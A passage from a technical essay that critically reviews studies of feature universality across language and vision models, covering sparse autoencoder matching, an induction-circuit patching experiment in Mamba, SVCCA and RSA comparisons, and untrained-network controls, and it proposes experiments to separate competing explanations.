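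The decline could instead occur because SAEs recover complex features less reliably. If so, two SAEs trained on the same model should also disagree more about complex features. They do, but disagreement is less strongly related to complexity than it is between different models. So at least part of the decline seems to come from differences between the language models, which is a problem for universality claims that rely on an average dominated by simple features.

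Wang and colleagues propose to cancel the effect of complexity by subtracting a feature's best correlation in the second Pythia model from its best correlation in Mamba. The absolute difference was below 0.05 for more than 60% of features, and they conclude that these features are consistently present in both architectures. But the difference can also be near zero when neither model has a match, so a feature that scores 0.15 in both comparisons would count as present. The subtraction also doesn't remove trivial matches, such as a single-token feature that scores 0.99 in both.

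The preprint's experiment on induction is more informative. For sequences of the form A B … A, Wang and colleagues asked which parts of Mamba carry the information that B comes next. They ran the model on a second sequence in which another token replaces B, and copied selected internal values from that run into the original one. If this lowers the logit of B, those values matter for predicting B.

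Replacing the running state just before the second A had by far the largest effect in layer 17. Tracing the information back showed that it enters this state one position after B, where the convolution combines A and B. When A appears again, the model retrieves B from the state. A transformer does the equivalent with a previous-token head and an induction head.

Because only the token after the first A changes, neither a repeated-token feature nor a fixed n-gram table can explain this result. Of the language-model results in this section, it is the clearest evidence of shared computation across architectures. But it concerns a single circuit, and Wang and colleagues acknowledge that they compared the two versions qualitatively. It also doesn't show how many of the matched SAE features take part in such circuits.

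### Matching whole feature spaces

Two dictionaries could contain different features but arrange them similarly. *Quantifying Feature Space Universality Across Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders* (Lan, Torr and colleagues, 2024) tested this on pairs of models with the same tokenizer, such as Pythia-70M and Pythia-160M, or Gemma 2 2B and Gemma 2 9B.

They first paired each feature in one SAE with the feature in the other whose activations correlated with it most strongly. They then used RSA and SVCCA to compare the two matrices of feature directions, in which corresponding rows are paired features. In most uses of CKA and RSA, the rows are inputs. RSA here measures whether features that are far apart in one model are also far apart in the other. SVCCA keeps the main directions of variation in each matrix, finds the weighted combinations of them that correlate most strongly, and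 averages those correlations.

Before scoring the pairs, Lan and colleagues removed features that fired most strongly on punctuation, spaces, line breaks or padding. They also removed pairs whose features had no word in common among their top five tokens, and cases where several features had the same partner. These filters usually left 10–30% of the pairs, but only 7% in a comparison of two Llama models.

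For Gemma 2, the SVCCA score between layer 11 of the smaller model and layer 21 of the larger was 0.70, compared with 0.009 for random pairings of the same features. The RSA score was lower, at 0.195, but random pairings scored only 0.0004. Nearly all pairs of layers after layer 0 scored significantly above chance.

The first filter removes some uninformative matches, but the second tends to keep trivial ones. Two features for the word "happy" will easily pass the second filter, while two features for the same abstract pattern may fail if they fire most strongly on different words. The scores then partly measure whether the features for "happy", "sad" and "Monday" have a similar arrangement in both models. Word co-occurrence could produce such an arrangement, as it does in embedding tables.

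The same applies to the tests on groups of features with related meanings, which Lan and colleagues selected by keywords, such as "rage" for emotions. In one pair of Pythia layers, 24 emotion features scored 0.83 on SVCCA, compared with 0.15 for shuffled pairs, and 228 time features scored 0.59, compared with 0.05. The shuffled score is higher for the smaller group because strong correlations are easier to find among fewer features. In Gemma, country features scored 0.39, which was not significantly above chance.

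Pairing features at random destroys every correspondence between them, including any that exist because two features fire on the same word. It therefore rules out chance but none of the three sources of agreement. An appendix compares SAEs from Pythia-70M with SAEs from a randomized copy of the model, which tests whether a trained model resembles a random one. Measuring the similarity that two models get from their input would require comparing two randomized models with each other.

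One could test whether simple statistics explain the similarity by replacing each feature's direction with an embedding of its top token, using a method such as word2vec trained separately for each model on different text. If the two sets of word vectors also scored about 0.70, word co-occurrence would be enough to account for the similarity of the feature spaces.

### Why the middle layers look most alike

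Lan and colleagues found the highest similarity scores in the middle layers. If much of the similarity comes from shared tokens, we would expect early layers to score highest, because the token is easiest to read there. They suggest that early layers have little content to compare and that late layers are too specific or complex.

*Semantic Convergence* (Son, Rathore and colleagues, 2025) found the same peak with Gemma 2 2B and 9B. The confirmation is only partly independent, because the paper used Lan and colleagues' method and a pair of models from their study. It also reported the average activation correlation of the paired features, which showed a different pattern.

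| Layers compared | SVCCA | RSA | Average activation correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | about 0.35 | below 0.08 | among the highest after filtering |
| Middle | 0.64–0.73 | 0.15–0.22 | about 0.60 before filtering |
| Late | about 0.37 for the last layer of the larger model | below 0.08 | up to 0.70 before filtering, and among the highest after it |

After Son and colleagues removed features for punctuation and similar tokens, activation correlations were highest between the two models' second layers, between their sixth layers, and between layers 22 and 39, which are near the end of each model. Their abstract nevertheless describes early and late layers as much less similar, which is true only when similarity is measured with SVCCA or RSA.

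Separating these measures resolves much of the puzzle. Shared tokens determine when features fire but not their directions. For example, the single-token features of two random embedding tables have an activation correlation of 1, but the unit-length directions within each table are all about √2 apart. The small differences from √2 are random and unrelated between the two models, so RSA is close to 0. SVCCA would be close to its score for random pairings, provided there are many more features than dimensions. Forced convergence at the token level therefore predicts high activation correlations and low geometric scores in early layers.

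Lan and colleagues also report that a group of features can have an average activation correlation of 0.6 but an SVCCA score of only 0.03. Trained embeddings share some geometry because of word co-occurrence, which may be why the early layers in Gemma score about 0.35 instead of 0.

One possible reason the geometry is more alike in the middle layers is that the models have computed similar concepts by then. Lan and colleagues point out that steering a model's behaviour by adding a vector to its activations often works best in middle layers. This supports the idea that middle layers represent concepts well, but it doesn't show that two models arrange those concepts in the same way.

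Simple co-occurrence statistics could also explain the peak. The first few layers may add information to each token about the words and topics it tends to occur with. Features for "happy" and "sad" would then move closer together in both models, even if neither model used the sentence's context. Selecting pairs by shared top tokens would make this effect more visible.

The peak may also depend on the method. For Gemma, Lan and colleagues computed correlations over only 22,500 tokens. A word that makes up one token in 10,000 would occur about twice, so a feature for that word could easily be matched to the wrong feature by chance. If early layers have more features for rare words, these mismatches would raise the activation correlations in those layers and lower the geometric scores. Lan and colleagues found that changing the number of tokens did not drastically alter their results, which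 is some evidence against this explanation. SVCCA scores can also change with the number of directions kept, which may differ between layers.

Four experiments could separate these explanations:

| Explanation for the middle-layer peak | Experiment | Result if it is correct |
|---|---|---|
| Similar computation in context | Measure within-token correlations in every layer | They are highest in the middle |
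| Word co-occurrence | Replace each feature's direction with the layer's average activation for its top token | SVCCA still peaks in the middle |
| Wrong pairs among rare features | Use millions of tokens and require a minimum number of firings | Early layers score higher |
| Number of directions | Keep the same number of features and directions in every layer | The peak shrinks |

The first experiment is the most important for universality. A middle-layer peak in within-token correlation would be evidence of similarity that the current token can't explain, although researchers would also have to rule out short phrases and topics as the cause. The second experiment is harder to interpret because a word's average activations can reflect the contexts in which it usually occurs. It can still show whether the similarity requires anything that varies between occurrences of the same word.

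Son and colleagues' tests of meaning are inconclusive. Features for emotions and time together scored 0.62, while features for countries and people together scored 0.03. Son and colleagues suggest the second score is low because models are unlikely to group countries and people together. But the first score comes from comparing layer 10 in both models, and the second from comparing layer 10 with layer 19, so the choice of layers may explain some of the difference.

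### Shared dimensions in vision networks

Chen and Bonner (2024), in *Universal Dimensions of Visual Representation*, included an untrained control in their main analysis. They took the principal components of a layer's activations as its dimensions and measured how well a weighted sum of another network's activations could predict each one on new images. A dimension's universality is its average prediction accuracy across the other networks, where 1 is perfect. They also measured how well brain scans of eight people viewing the same 872 photographs could predict each dimension.

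| Set of networks | Networks | Dimensions |
|---|---|---|
| Same design, different seeds | 20 | 36,596 |
| Different architectures | 19 | 149,743 |
| Same architecture, different tasks | 9 | 43,132 |
| Untrained, different seeds | 20 | 9,413 |

In all three trained sets, universality was near 0 for most dimensions but close to 1 for a small group. These highly universal dimensions appeared at every depth that Chen and Bonner sampled, including the deepest layers. They were also the most similar to the brain, and fewer than ten per network were enough to preserve most of the network's representational similarity to the brain.

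The untrained networks also had highly universal dimensions. Chen and Bonner attribute these to image statistics, because the networks had learned nothing. So a high universality score isn't by itself evidence of learning. But similarity to the brain rose steeply among the most universal dimensions in trained networks, while in untrained networks it rose only slightly and stayed much lower.

This control rules out the explanation that random filters applied to photographs produce the brain-like dimensions. It does not rule out the possibility that they come from simple statistics that networks learn from photographs during training. The agreement across tasks, which included classifying objects, detecting how far an image had been rotated and solving jigsaw puzzles, is ambiguous for the same reason. Chen and Bonner take it as a sign of general-purpose representations, but the energy profile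 of first-layer filters barely changes even when the labels are random.

Some evidence suggests that the shared dimensions represent more than simple image features such as edges. Chen and Bonner plotted images by their values on the 100 most universal dimensions from a late layer of the networks trained on different tasks. Photographs of animals, food and sports formed separate groups. Edges alone are unlikely to produce such groups, although colour and background could contribute, since many sports photographs show grass.

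Their method makes a stricter test fairly easy. Researchers could predict each universal dimension from an untrained network's activations and the image's colours and edge strengths, then measure how much the prediction leaves unexplained. They could also repeat the analysis with networks trained on random labels. If those networks had the same late dimensions with the same similarity to the brain, training on photographs would be enough to explain them. If the dimensions disappeared, they would have to depend on learning something meaningful about the images, whether from labels or from a task such as solving jigsaw puzzles.
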